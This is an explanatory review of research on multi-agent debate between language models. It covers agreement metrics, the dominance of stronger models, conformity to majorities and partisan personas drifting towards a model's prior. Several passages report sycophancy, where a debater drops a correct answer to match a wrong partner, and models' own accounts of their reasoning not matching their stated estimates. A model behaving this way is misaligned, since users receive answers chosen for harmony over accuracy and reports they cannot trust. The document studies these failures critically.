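# Do Language Models Cooperate or Compete When They Debate?

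## What a debate between language models is, and what counts as cooperation

In a debate between language models, two or more of these text-generating programs answer a question, or defend positions on it, and reply to one another over several rounds. Some researchers run debates to get a more accurate answer than one model gives alone. Others use them to simulate political argument between people, or to help a judge who knows less than the debaters work out which of them is right. The models often end up agreeing, and Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Inter-Consistency of Large Language Models Collaboration*, concluded that models of comparable ability possess "a spirit of collaboration". That conclusion doesn't settle how much of the agreement comes from the models themselves and how much from their instructions, the payoffs and the choice of partner.

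In an invented example, two models are asked whether pasta takes longer to cook on a high mountain than at sea level. The first answers that it does, because water boils at a lower temperature up there. The second answers that it takes less time, because the water boils sooner. Each then reads the other's answer, and the second replies that the first has a good point and that the pasta takes longer.

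This could be cooperation, since the pair had a right answer to find and the second model dropped a wrong one. It could be persuasion, if the remark about temperature made the difference, or conformity, if the second model would have moved to whatever its partner answered. Or the second model's answers to this question may be unstable, and it would have changed its answer anyway. This last possibility is plausible, because in *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) about 36% of groups that began split were unanimous by round twelve when the models only reflected on the question, without debating. Persuasion, conformity and instability explain why an answer changed, while cooperation describes what the models were trying to achieve, so it is compatible with any of them.

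### Three formats

In an **answer-seeking debate**, each model answers the same question independently, reads the other answers and may then revise its own. The best-known version, Society of Minds, comes from Du and colleagues' *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) and uses several copies of one model. A script shows each copy what the others wrote and asks for an updated answer. This repeats for a number of rounds, and a majority vote typically settles any remaining disagreement. Each model chooses its own position, can change it at any point, and is not rewarded for holding out or giving in. Du and colleagues found the models rather "agreeable", though a group need not converge, and some groups converged on a wrong answer.

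In an **assigned-side debate**, researchers tell each model what position to defend, regardless of what it would have answered by itself. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, had a model write life stories for 40 Republican and 40 Democratic characters, including each party's stance on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. At every turn, the model received one character's story, the topic and the conversation so far, and wrote that character's next reply. Before the debate and after each full cycle of speakers, the researchers asked every character to rate the severity of the problem from 0 to 10. No character could see another's ratings or its own earlier ones. The debate had no judge, prize or rule about conceding, so a character could soften its position or stand firm, and only its life story kept it to its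 party's stance.

The framework in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang and colleagues, 2023) is a less pure case. The affirmative side gives its own answer. The prompt for the negative side then states that it disagrees, and asks for reasons and an answer. The negative side must therefore disagree, but neither debater is assigned an answer. Both debaters are also told that they need not fully agree, "as our objective is to find the correct answer", which gives them a shared goal. After each round, a third model acts as judge and decides whether the debate has produced a solution and can stop. Liang and colleagues tried different strengths of the instruction to disagree and got good results only from a moderate one.

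In a **judged debate**, each model tries to win. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave two models a science-fiction story of roughly 7,000 tokens (word fragments) and a question about it with one right and one wrong answer. They assigned one answer to each debater and told each, "Your goal is to persuade the judge that your answer is correct." The debaters wrote their arguments simultaneously for three rounds, quoting from the story, and a judge who had not read the story picked an answer. In some runs the debaters redrafted their arguments after a critique, and the researchers instructed them not to concede anything and to revise any draft that had done so by accident. Because one of the assigned answers is always wrong, the format requires one of the two models to argue for something false.

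Other judged debates use similar terms. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the rules shown to the debaters also state that their goal is to win by persuading the judge. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) assigned models to propose or oppose policy motions, which have no answer key. Its judging criteria penalize giving way, since an unanswered argument counts as conceded and a debater who shifts position loses credibility.

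In most of these experiments, the only incentive to win is a sentence in the prompt, and nothing happens to a model that loses. Competition can still shape the arguments through the way researchers select them. For many of their debaters, Khan and colleagues sampled several candidate arguments, in some cases 32, and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. This selects for persuasive text whether or not the debater has any inclination to win. Training a model on its wins goes further, because the result of one debate then changes how the model argues in the next.

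### Goals, payoffs and agreement

Game theory classifies situations by how the participants' interests align, and research on cooperation between AI systems uses the same scheme. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes situations of pure common interest, mixed motives and purely conflicting interest, and describes cooperation as possible in the first two. Under pure common interest, all agents share the same goal and only have to coordinate (*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). Pure conflict between two parties is zero-sum, meaning that the sum of their payoffs, $u_1 + u_2$, is the same in every outcome, so anything one side gains the other loses.

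A judged debate is zero-sum. If one debater wins with probability $p$, the other wins with probability $1 - p$, so no argument can raise both probabilities. An answer-seeking debate is close to common interest, if we assume that every participant's goal is a correct final answer. Taubenfeld and colleagues' partisans are harder to classify because their instructions specify no payoff. The characters' life stories imply that they have opposed political aims, but nothing in the exchange rewards them for advancing those aims.

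A debate can mix cooperation and competition. Suppose two models both gain if the group answers correctly, and each model gains a little extra if the group adopts that model's first answer. The models then have reason to look for the truth together but also to defend their own first answers. The survey *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) calls such mixtures "coopetition".

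Researchers use the word "debate" for both competition and collaboration. *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* (2025), another survey, gives debate as its example of competition, while Xiong and colleagues use debate to study what their title calls "collaboration." The disagreement is mostly about wording, and it goes away once one asks what each debater stands to gain.

Agreement is a poor guide to whether models are cooperating, because models with a shared goal may do better by disagreeing. For example, suppose three models share the goal of answering correctly, each is right on 80% of questions, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote among them is right about 90% of the time ($0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$). If the second and third models instead adopt the first one's answer, the group always agrees but is right only 80% of the time.

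Rivals can still agree on much. Two debaters on opposite sides of a motion about a carbon tax may accept the same figure for last year's emissions but disagree about what follows from it. Accepting the figure may even improve a debater's chance of winning, since a judge will probably trust a debater who does not dispute the obvious.

A model can also say it agrees without changing its position. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) measured the two separately. Instructions about tone changed how much agreement the models reported, yet the models switched to a different option in only 4.1–5.2% of turns. Polite phrases such as "that's a valid point" are therefore weak evidence that a model has changed its position, and even weaker evidence of why it did.

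### Behaviour and motive

"Disagreement fell from one round to the next" is a claim about behaviour that anyone can check by counting answers. "The models have a spirit of collaboration" sounds like a claim about motive, though it need not imply anything about inner experience. At its most modest, it means that the models have a stable tendency to work towards a joint result, which would persist if the wording or reward changed.

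Xiong and colleagues inferred a cooperative spirit from the models' behaviour, because their answers converged and the joint answers were mostly better than those of either model alone. But the prompt contributed to this behaviour. The researchers began even-handedly, telling each model that its partner's opinion "is not always true" and that it could use that opinion to revise its choice or defend it. After presenting the partner's argument, however, they included the question "Do you think I am more reasonable?" A model that answers yes may be collaborating, or it may be giving the answer that a leading question invites. The published result does not show which, because the models in these debates all worked under much the same wording.

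To separate a model's own tendency to cooperate from the effect of the debate's setup, one would keep the model fixed and change the instruction or the payoff. If the model concedes even when conceding loses it the debate, the tendency probably belongs to the model. If the agreement disappears when the invitation to revise is removed, the invitation caused much of it. A further check is to change the model's partner while keeping the instructions the same.

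Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* that observers can also easily mistake sycophancy, agreement that puts harmony above the task, for cooperation. In their example of an answer-seeking debate, one debater abandons a correct answer to match its partner's wrong one. To an observer, this looks the same as the pasta exchange, except that here the debater who changes its answer was right.

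Asking the models does not settle the matter either. Prasad and Nguyen had debaters privately record their estimated chance of winning and their reasoning about it. The reasoning sometimes did not match the estimate, so a model's account of why it agreed deserves similar caution.

### What "comparable capabilities" means

The claim about a spirit of collaboration concerns models of comparable capability, which in practice means models with similar scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Xiong and colleagues used seven benchmarks of multiple-choice and yes/no questions that test commonsense reasoning. Three models had nearly equal average scores, with 79.21% for ChatGPT, 79.34% for an older version called ChatGPT-0301, and 79.31% for Davinci-003, a model from the same company built to continue text rather than to chat.

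Two models can have equal scores but make different mistakes. Xiong and colleagues also reported how often both models in a pair were right, and the frequencies of the other combinations of right and wrong answers can be found by subtraction. The table gives the results for the three pairs they treated as evenly matched. The third pair is two smaller open models, LLaMA and Vicuna, which averaged 68.58% and 66.87%.

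| Pair (first and second model) | Both right | Only the first right | Only the second right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Davinci-003 | 70.35% | 8.86% | 8.96% | 11.83% |
| ChatGPT and ChatGPT-0301 | 77.14% | 2.07% | 2.20% | 18.59% |
| LLaMA and Vicuna | 53.74% | 14.84% | 13.13% | 18.29% |

ChatGPT and Davinci-003 disagree about the right answer on about 18% of questions, compared with about 4% for ChatGPT and its older version. Debate therefore has far more to correct in the first pair, while the second pair starts out close to agreement. Five of the seven question sets offer only two answers, so when both models are wrong on those sets, they must have chosen the same answer. Xiong and colleagues sent only disagreements to debate, so debate could not correct these shared errors.

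Two models with similar averages can also differ widely on a particular kind of question. LLaMA's and Vicuna's averages differ by less than two points, but on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, LLaMA scored 71.60% and Vicuna 60.45%. On αNLI, which asks for the most likely explanation of an event, Vicuna was ahead by more than seven points. The two don't seem evenly matched on either set.

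Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so shared mistakes need to be measured separately. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. This overlap was substantially higher for accurate models, and for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Choosing two strong, evenly matched debaters therefore tends to select models that share errors.

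Language models can share many of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models tested answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote among them scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making AI reasoning auditable, concludes that an extra debater helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the others', and that a debate among copies of one model approximates a single model. It presents this as a consequence of a modelling assumption, not as a theorem, but the Colombian results are consistent with it. Models that agree on a wrong option may each have been misled by the same distractor, without any cooperation.

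## Do evenly matched models reach agreement more readily?

Xiong and colleagues published their conclusion about a spirit of collaboration in December 2023. They based it on a procedure called FORD (Formal Debate), which they ran on evenly matched pairs, mismatched pairs and groups of three. The instructions hardly changed from pair to pair, so the results give some idea of whether evenly matched models agree more readily than others.

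### The FORD procedure

The seven question sets contained 11,413 questions. A typical one gives two possible reasons why a woman lost her place in a queue: more people joined it, or she stepped out. Four of the six models came from OpenAI: ChatGPT, ChatGPT-0301, Davinci-003 and the much stronger GPT-4. The other two, LLaMA and Vicuna, each had 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Vicuna was LLaMA with extra training on about 70,000 chat conversations.

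Each model first answered every question alone and gave a short explanation. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's output, to zero to make the answers reproducible. The models then debated only the questions on which they disagreed.

One model, the proponent, went first. It saw the question, its own explanation and its partner's, and could either switch to the partner's answer or write a new defence of its own. If it defended its answer, the opponent saw the new argument and faced the same choice. The two alternated until they agreed or reached a limit, which was four turns for ChatGPT and its older version and six for the other pairs. To discourage switching, the researchers showed each debater its partner's explanations without the letter of the option they supported.

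Each debate ended with a summary, which used a template to join the arguments with words such as "argues" and "compromises". The agreed answer became the result. If the models still disagreed, every argument in the debate counted as one vote for the option it supported. In a variant, GPT-4 read the debate and picked the answer, which raised the average accuracy of ChatGPT and Davinci-003 from 81.63% to 82.29%.

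### INCON and dominance

Xiong and colleagues measured disagreement with **INCON**, the share of questions on which at least two of the models give different answers. For $n$ models and $m$ questions,

$$\text{INCON} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Phi(p_k^1,\dots,p_k^n),$$

where $p_k^i$ is model $i$'s answer to question $k$, and $\Phi$ equals 1 if any two of the answers differ and 0 if they are all the same.

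If two models answer ten questions and disagree on three, their INCON is 30%. If one model then switches to the other's answer on two of those three, INCON falls to 10%, whether the model's original answers were right or wrong. Adding a third model can raise INCON but never lower it, because a question counts as a disagreement if even one model's answer differs.

A model's **dominance** is the share of initial disagreements in which the other model gives way. Suppose models A and B initially disagree on 20 questions. B gives way on 9, A gives way on 7, and 4 remain unsettled. A's dominance is then 9/20, or 45%, and B's is 7/20, or 35%. In the published results, the two shares add up to 100% for every pair, so either every disagreement ended with one model giving way or the researchers left out the unsettled ones.

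### Even and uneven pairs

Models of different types began with an INCON of about 20–30% on almost every question set. INCON fell from round to round for all three evenly matched pairs. It ended close to zero on every set for ChatGPT and Davinci-003, and also for ChatGPT and its older version, who agreed on nearly every question after two rounds. LLaMA and Vicuna still disagreed on a noticeable share of questions when their debates ended.

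Debate improved accuracy too. ChatGPT and Davinci-003 averaged 81.63% together, compared with 79.31% for Davinci-003, the better of the two, alone. The two versions of ChatGPT reached 80.05% together, compared with 79.34% for the better version alone, and LLaMA and Vicuna reached 71.84%, compared with 68.58% for the better model alone. The debated answers were more accurate than the better model's own answers in 20 of the 21 combinations of model pair and question set.

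For the mismatched pairs, Xiong and colleagues used only e-CARE, a set of questions about causes and effects, and PIQA, the set on everyday physical tasks. On e-CARE, dominance was split 53.69% to 46.31% between ChatGPT and Davinci-003, so each gave way about as often as the other, but 7.64% to 92.36% between ChatGPT and GPT-4. LLaMA was much weaker than ChatGPT, yet at 39.94% to 60.06% it did better against ChatGPT than ChatGPT did against GPT-4. Xiong and colleagues called LLaMA a bad debater because it mostly just repeated that its option was more plausible, and they thought this made ChatGPT waver.

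INCON also fell in the mismatched debates, and Xiong and colleagues said those models showed a spirit of collaboration too. Evenly matched and mismatched debates differ more clearly in how often they ended on the right answer. Both e-CARE and PIQA offer two options per question, so when two models disagree, exactly one of them is right. The table compares how often the stronger model was right when a disagreement began, how often it prevailed, and how often the debate ended on the right answer. The dominance figures are as published, and the rest are derived by subtraction from the published accuracies.

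| Pair (stronger model first) | Question set | Stronger model right at the start | Stronger model's dominance | Debate ended on the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Davinci-003 | e-CARE | 55% | 54% | 68% |
| ChatGPT and Davinci-003 | PIQA | 59% | 53% | 78% |
| GPT-4 and ChatGPT | e-CARE | 67% | 92% | 67% |
| GPT-4 and ChatGPT | PIQA | 90% | 89% | 76% |
| ChatGPT and LLaMA | e-CARE | 72% | 60% | 52% |
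| ChatGPT and LLaMA | PIQA | 68% | 68% | 51% |

Debates between ChatGPT and Davinci-003 ended on the right answer clearly more often than the roughly 50% expected if the models had conceded without regard to who was right. Debates between ChatGPT and LLaMA did no better than chance, although ChatGPT had been right in roughly 70% of the disagreements. On e-CARE, ChatGPT conceded to GPT-4 92% of the time, despite having been right in a third of the cases. Debate between these two models reached 85.96% accuracy on e-CARE, the same as GPT-4 alone, and 92.71% on PIQA, below the 95.21% that GPT-4 scored alone.

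The case for collaboration between equals therefore rests on the quality of their agreements more than on how readily they reached them. The even split in dominance adds little to it. Imagine two debaters who ignore each other's arguments, each giving way with probability $q$ whenever its turn comes. The proponent has the first chance to give way, so with no limit on turns the opponent prevails with probability

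$$q + (1-q)^2q + (1-q)^4q + \dots = \frac{1}{2-q}.$$

For $q = 0.2$ this is about 56%, which would look like a well-balanced debate. But these two debaters could not end on the right answer as often as 78% of the time.

### A third debater, and who speaks first

Xiong and colleagues also held debates among three models, with up to nine turns. ChatGPT, Davinci-003 and ChatGPT-0301, which have similar average scores, together scored 83.79% on e-CARE and 84.06% on PIQA. Alone, each scored below 82% on both datasets. When GPT-4 replaced ChatGPT-0301, the group scored 84.78% on e-CARE and 86.02% on PIQA, but its PIQA score was nine points lower than GPT-4's alone.

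The dominance figures for these groups suggest that being outnumbered reduced a model's influence. Davinci-003's dominance on e-CARE fell from 46.31% against ChatGPT alone to 7.24% when ChatGPT-0301 joined the debate, and on PIQA it fell from 46.96% to 4.87%. The two versions of ChatGPT disagree on only about 4% of e-CARE questions, so Davinci-003 was nearly always outnumbered two to one. GPT-4's dominance on e-CARE also fell, from 92.36% against ChatGPT to 53.35% against ChatGPT and Davinci-003 together. These comparisons are rough because dominance is defined for two debaters, and the definition doesn't specify which model gets the credit when two win together.

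Speaking order had a smaller effect. When Davinci-003 spoke first instead of ChatGPT, accuracy fell from 83.74% to 82.52% on e-CARE and from 84.60% to 84.44% on PIQA, and the pair agreed sooner. Reversing the order of the two ChatGPT versions lowered accuracy by 0.14 points on e-CARE and 1.36 on PIQA. In each case, debate was still more accurate than the better model alone. Faster agreement came with slightly less accurate answers here, which is another reason not to treat it as a sign of good collaboration.

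All of these reversals involved evenly matched pairs, and speaking order may matter differently when one model is stronger. *When Order Matters* (2026) examined groups with one strong and two weak debaters. The strong model's influence grew with its lead in ability in both positions, but it grew faster when the model spoke last (a slope of 0.90) than when it spoke first (about 0.51). The relationship between the strong model's lead and the accuracy of the final answer did not differ significantly between the two positions.

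### Other explanations for the agreement

FORD was an answer-seeking debate in which the models chose their own positions and lost nothing by conceding. The results are therefore weak evidence of what models do when they would lose something by conceding.

The question "Do you think I am more reasonable?" was one of several parts of the prompt that pushed the debaters towards agreement. The prompt also told each debater that "there should and must be a more plausible answer in the choices", and it asked for a final answer on every turn, which left no room to stay undecided. It presented the partner's argument in the first person, in the same voice as the instructions, so "I" referred to both the rival debater and whoever had set the task. A chat model trained to satisfy the person instructing it might concede for that reason, which would be deference to a user more than cooperation with another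 model.

The three-model debates provide a partial check on the effect of the leading question. Their prompt used a much more neutral question, asking each debater whether the other opinions were "more reasonable? or more unreasonable?", and INCON still fell considerably. The leading question therefore probably doesn't fully explain the drop, though adding a third debater changes the debate in other ways too.

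Xiong and colleagues ran no self-reflection control, in which a model reconsiders its answer without seeing a peer's. Setting the temperature to zero does not replace this control, because a new prompt can change a model's answer even without randomness. The omission affects the best evidence for collaboration, which comes from debates between ChatGPT and Davinci-003. A model may drop a wrong answer more easily than a right one when it reconsiders. If so, these debates would tend to end on the right answer even if neither model's arguments had any effect.

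LLaMA and Vicuna are the strongest evidence against the view that evenly matched models agree readily. Xiong and colleagues suggested that a gap in capability kept the two models from agreeing, but the models' average scores differ by less than two points. Low ability seems a better explanation than unequal ability. A model that cannot assess an argument may keep or change its answer for no good reason, and either will prevent agreement. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) provides some evidence of such unjustified changes. In that study, Llama 3.1 8B failed to reach consensus about twice as often as the 70B version (28–31% of debates against 8–15%), even though it changed its verdict more often than any other model.

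### Similar models and the majority

Equal scores do not make two models similar, and similarity may matter more for agreement. Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), treated debate as a problem of inference and concluded that similar models tend to converge on the majority opinion. In their framework a model does not respond directly to the words in front of it. It infers a latent concept $\theta$, roughly an idea of what lies behind the question, and then generates an answer from that concept. After reading the question $x$ and the replies $z_1,\dots,z_n$ from the previous round, a model with parameters $\phi$ gives each concept a probability of

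$$P(\theta \mid x, z_1,\dots,z_n,\phi) \;\propto\; P(\theta\mid\phi)\,P(x\mid\theta,\phi)\prod_{j=1}^{n}P(z_j\mid\theta,\phi).$$

The question contributes one factor to this product, and each reply contributes another. Suppose there are only two possible concepts, A and B, and that before any debate the model favours B by 10 to 1. Suppose also that each reply pointing to A is twice as likely under A as under B. Four such replies multiply the odds for A by $2^4 = 16$, so the model now favours A by 16 to 10. Ten replies put A ahead by about 100 to 1, whether or not A is true.

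Estornell and Liu proved two limiting results from this. If all $n$ debaters are identical, the probability that the most likely concept changes from one round to the next approaches zero as $n$ grows without limit. If $m$ of the replies share the same most likely concept, then as $m$ grows without limit, what a model generates next depends only on that concept and not on the question. They also proved that the more debaters share a misconception, the lower the expected accuracy at the end of the debate.

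The theory makes strong assumptions, mainly that once the concept is fixed, neither the question nor the other replies have any further effect on the answer. The product also treats replies as independent evidence given the concept, although copies of one model often repeat each other's mistakes. The first limiting result requires identical models, and its extension to "very similar" ones is only informal. The theory doesn't cover two debaters who disagree, because neither side has a majority. It bears more directly on the three-model debates in FORD, where Davinci-003 rarely prevailed against two near-copies of ChatGPT, although the limiting results are for a number of models approaching infinity.

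An experiment with larger groups supports the general idea. Estornell and Liu picked a target answer at random and showed a model eleven replies, varying how many gave that answer. The more replies gave the target answer, the more often the model gave it too. They found this pattern with GPT-3.5, Mistral and two versions of Llama. Since they had picked the answer at random, its correctness cannot explain the effect, which is much closer to conformity than to collaboration. Showing the model only the five most dissimilar replies weakened the effect.

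Converging on the majority answer can still improve accuracy. Debate raised the accuracy of six copies of GPT-3.5 on arithmetic problems from 53% to 88%. This is consistent with the theory if wrong answers are scattered, since the right answer may then be the most common one even when barely half of the copies have it. If the copies share a misconception, converging on the majority answer would lead them to the wrong answer.

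More capable models are better at resisting a mistaken majority, but even they usually fail to correct it. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), a study of debates on logical reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini corrected a wrong majority in 34.4% and 30.0% of cases, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6% of cases in one of the groups. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* that accuracy could fall over the course of a debate even when the stronger models were in the majority.

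Replacing copies of one model with different models changes less than the theory might suggest. The appendix to *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports similar rates of sycophancy in teams of one model and in two mixed teams. Mixing models may mostly affect what they say. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, copies of one model under hostile instructions reported leaning towards disagreement in 12.0% of replies, compared with 43.7% for models from different families. Both groups rarely changed their chosen option, and did so at similar rates.

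### Who moves whom

Dominance in FORD suggested that the stronger model keeps its answer and the weaker one changes its own. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea with seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These were a large and a small model from each of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The models judged whether a text was positive or negative, whether it was sarcastic or literal, and whether the answer to a commonsense question was yes or no.

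Two models first answered independently, each with an explanation. Where they disagreed, one model (the listener) received both its own answer and explanation and those of the other model (the speaker), then answered again. The researchers repeated each step ten times and measured how the probabilities of the listener's answers changed. If a listener never calls a text sarcastic on its own, but does so in seven of ten runs after reading the response of a speaker that does, the influence score for that text is 0.7. They kept a separate score for backfiring, in which the listener becomes more likely to give its original answer.

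Most scores were above 0.5, so listeners often gave up their first answer after a single exchange. The scores depended more on the listener than on the speaker. Across models and tasks, susceptibility (a model's average score as listener) had a standard deviation of 0.19, compared with 0.10 for persuasiveness (its average score as speaker). Gemma 27B was the most susceptible of the large models on every task and also one of the more persuasive. On the sarcasm task, it gave the same answer in all ten runs for about 98% of texts when answering alone, but still had a susceptibility of 0.89.

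Models of almost equal size could influence each other very unequally. On the sarcasm task, Qwen 72B moved Llama 70B by 0.53, but Llama moved Qwen by only 0.13, and Qwen often shifted further toward its own answer. Laustsen and colleagues found no systematic advantage for larger models in mixed pairs. The advantage that first appeared came mostly from pairs of identical models. The small Gemma and Llama models were at least as influential as their larger versions, while the small Qwen was much less influential than the large one.

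Models were moved more by their own copies than by other models only in some cases. A model can disagree with a copy of itself only on texts where its answers vary from run to run, so a fair comparison with other speakers should use texts where both models' answers vary. On such texts in the sarcasm task, a copy moved GPT-OSS 20B by 0.67, while the other large models moved it by 0.14–0.21. That difference almost disappeared on the sentiment task. Llama 70B showed the opposite pattern on the sentiment task, where a copy moved it by 0.56 and other models moved it by 0.81–0.91.

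Small changes to a model's prompt could matter as much as the choice of partner. When Qwen 72B's prompt no longer included its own earlier answer, Llama's influence on it in the sarcasm task rose from 0.13 to 0.76. The same change barely affected Llama. Much of Qwen's apparent resistance to influence therefore depended on having its earlier answer in the prompt. FORD showed every debater its own earlier arguments, and some models may have kept their positions for this reason.

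These experiments are a limited test of FORD. They cover one exchange in which only the listener can change its answer, so they measure influence rather than whether two models end up agreeing. The researchers also used compressed versions of the models. FORD matched its pairs by accuracy, and size is only a rough guide to ability.

Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, did measure ability on the task itself. They put two copies of one model, the receivers, in a group with a different model, the peer, and compared the result with a group of three receivers to account for changes that receivers would have made among themselves. Among receivers that started out wrong while the peer was right, the share that were right after one exchange ranged from 14.7% to 83.3% across nine combinations of models and mathematics questions. The gap in ability did not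 significantly predict this share ($r = 0.251$, $p = 0.516$), though nine combinations are too few to reliably detect a moderate relationship.

The gap did predict how much accuracy the receivers gained ($r = 0.862$). Gemma 12B was 9.1 points more accurate than Qwen 7B, and GPT-OSS 120B was 21.5 points more accurate. Qwen took up their correct answers at similar rates, 62.2% for Gemma and 60.4% for GPT-OSS. But its accuracy rose 7.9 points with Gemma and 16.9 with GPT-OSS, because GPT-OSS was right more often when Qwen was wrong.

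A weaker peer can be just as influential but help much less. On questions that require combining several facts, Gemma 12B adopted Qwen 7B's correct answers 62.5% of the time, although Qwen was 10.8 points less accurate. Gemma also abandoned more of its own correct answers, and its net gain was only 1.2 points.

On this account, a strong model dominates largely because it is right more often. That fits GPT-4's debates with ChatGPT on PIQA, where GPT-4 was right in 90% of the disagreements and prevailed in 89%, but not their debates on e-CARE, where GPT-4 was right in only 67% and prevailed in 92%.

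## Models assigned opposite sides in open discussion

In FORD, each model defended its own answer, so a concession could simply be a correction. When a model is assigned a side, abandoning that side means departing from its instructions. If the debate also has no judge or prize, there is no reward for standing firm or penalty for giving in.

In open discussion, most models move away from their assigned side, but seldom to the midpoint between the two sides. They tend to drift towards what researchers call the underlying model's prior, the opinion it gives when it has no assigned side. Two debaters built on the same model share a prior, so both can drift towards it and end up closer together without either persuading the other. However, some models keep their side to the end, and a few groups of like-minded debaters have become more extreme.

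### Partisans who drifted towards their model's own view

Taubenfeld and colleagues had already observed the drift in 2024, in experiments with models that are now old and small. They used a version of GPT-3.5 for the main results and Mistral 7B and Solar 10.7B as checks. To find the model's own leaning, they added a third debater to the Republican and the Democrat. This "Default agent" had no life story, only the line "You are an American". The three spoke in turn, and for each topic the researchers averaged the private 0–10 ratings over 40 debates with different characters.

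The Default agent's ratings barely changed, and the partisans' ratings moved towards them. On gun violence, racism and climate change, the Default agent leaned towards the Democrats, so the Republicans moved a long way. On illegal immigration, it had no clear lean, and the two partisans moved towards a middle ground. Most of the movement came in the first cycle of replies, with little after the third.

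The partisans drifted in the same direction when the researchers left out the Default agent, so its persuasion can't be the only cause. Republican agents also became more moderate when they talked only to each other and had no opponent to concede to.

Taubenfeld and colleagues then changed the prior directly. They wrote ten neutrally worded questions about politics, had a model produce 90 more, and collected 20 answers to each from a partisan agent. They fine-tuned Mistral (trained it further) on the resulting 2,000 answers and reran the debates with the original life stories. After training on Republican answers, all three debaters, including the Democrat, rated climate change as less serious and illegal immigration as more serious. Training on Democratic answers moved most ratings the other way and left some almost unchanged.

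Stronger training had a larger effect. On racism, the Default agent's final rating was 8.4 out of 10 before training. After training, it ranged from 5.1 down to 1.9, with lower ratings when training adjusted more of the model. A further stage, which taught the model to prefer Republican answers to Democratic ones, lowered the rating to 0.4.

This is good evidence that the prior causes the agents' positions, because the instructions stayed the same while the prior changed. It is less informative about the drift, because training shifted the ratings throughout the debate. Part of the effect may be that the retrained model plays a more conservative Democrat from the first reply.

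The ratings also leave out some of what the characters did. In a published sample debate on climate change, the Republican ends up "open to finding a solution that balances both sides", but he keeps his party's priorities and still insists that illegal immigration is the more pressing problem.

### Like-minded groups that hardened

Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, ran a similar experiment with five other models, including Llama 3.2 and GPT-4o-mini. Their debates had an opening statement, ten rounds and a closing statement. A separate model, Mistral 7B, rather than the agents themselves, rated each statement from 1 to 7 for how strongly the speaker agreed with a proposal such as stricter gun control.

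Republicans again tended to drift towards the neutral agent, whose views were usually closer to the Democrats'. The new result was that two Republicans became more extreme on illegal immigration when a neutral agent joined them, and two Democrats did so on gun violence and abortion. In the gun debates, the neutral agent moved with the Democrats. Without a neutral agent, pairs from either party rarely became more extreme, and one of the two Republicans typically dropped its persona and argued against the other.

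Bandaru and colleagues present this as a challenge to the earlier finding that like-minded agents moderate each other. But the conflict appears only on some topics and only when a neutral agent is present. Their setup also instructed the partisans to influence the neutral agent, which the 2024 debates did not. This gave allied agents a reason to press their case, which may explain the hardening better than their like-mindedness does. The researchers did not test these two explanations separately.

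The measure of hardening is also uncertain. A group counted as hardening if its average scores trended away from the neutral value of 4, and each trend was based on ten debates. A judge that scores how strongly a statement agrees may also give a higher score to a speaker who has only become more emphatic.

Small changes in the setup had visible effects. The strongest hardening came from two Democrats and a neutral agent who were all women and knew it of each other, on illegal immigration. Announcing that a closing statement was due also changed where Republicans ended up. On average they moved further from their opening position, by about 2.2 times the distance they had already drifted by mid-debate, and without the announcement this last jump almost vanished. (The figure is an average of ratios, so a few debates with very little earlier drift could inflate it.)

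### Why drift to a shared prior is not compromise

Suppose two debaters rate a statement on a scale from −2 to +2 and start at opposite ends. If each moves a quarter of the way towards the other, they end at +1 and −1. If they instead ignore each other and each moves halfway towards a shared prior of +1.5, they end at +1.75 and −0.25. In both cases the gap between them shrinks from 4 to 2.

The two cases differ in the midpoint, which stays at 0 in the first and moves to +0.75 in the second. A measure that tracks only disagreement, such as INCON, cannot distinguish them. No measure can if the prior lies halfway between the debaters. For example, the partisans who met in the middle on illegal immigration may have compromised, or they may have drifted to a prior that was already in the middle.

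Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, estimated how much each kind of movement contributes. They assigned opinions to two copies of a model on twelve topics, from vaccination to whether pizza is better than sushi, and let them argue for five rounds. Leaving out some terms, their equation for the change in debater $i$'s opinion in one round is

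$$\Delta x_i = \alpha\,(x_j - x_i) + \beta\,(b - x_i),$$

where $x_j$ is the partner's opinion and $b$ is a fixed point for the topic, which the researchers inferred from the data. A large $\alpha$ means that the partner matters, and a large $\beta$ means that the debater is heading for $b$ whatever the partner's opinion. In the full model both effects fade over the rounds, and extra terms cover a habit of agreeing with any statement and a pull towards the first speaker's opening position.

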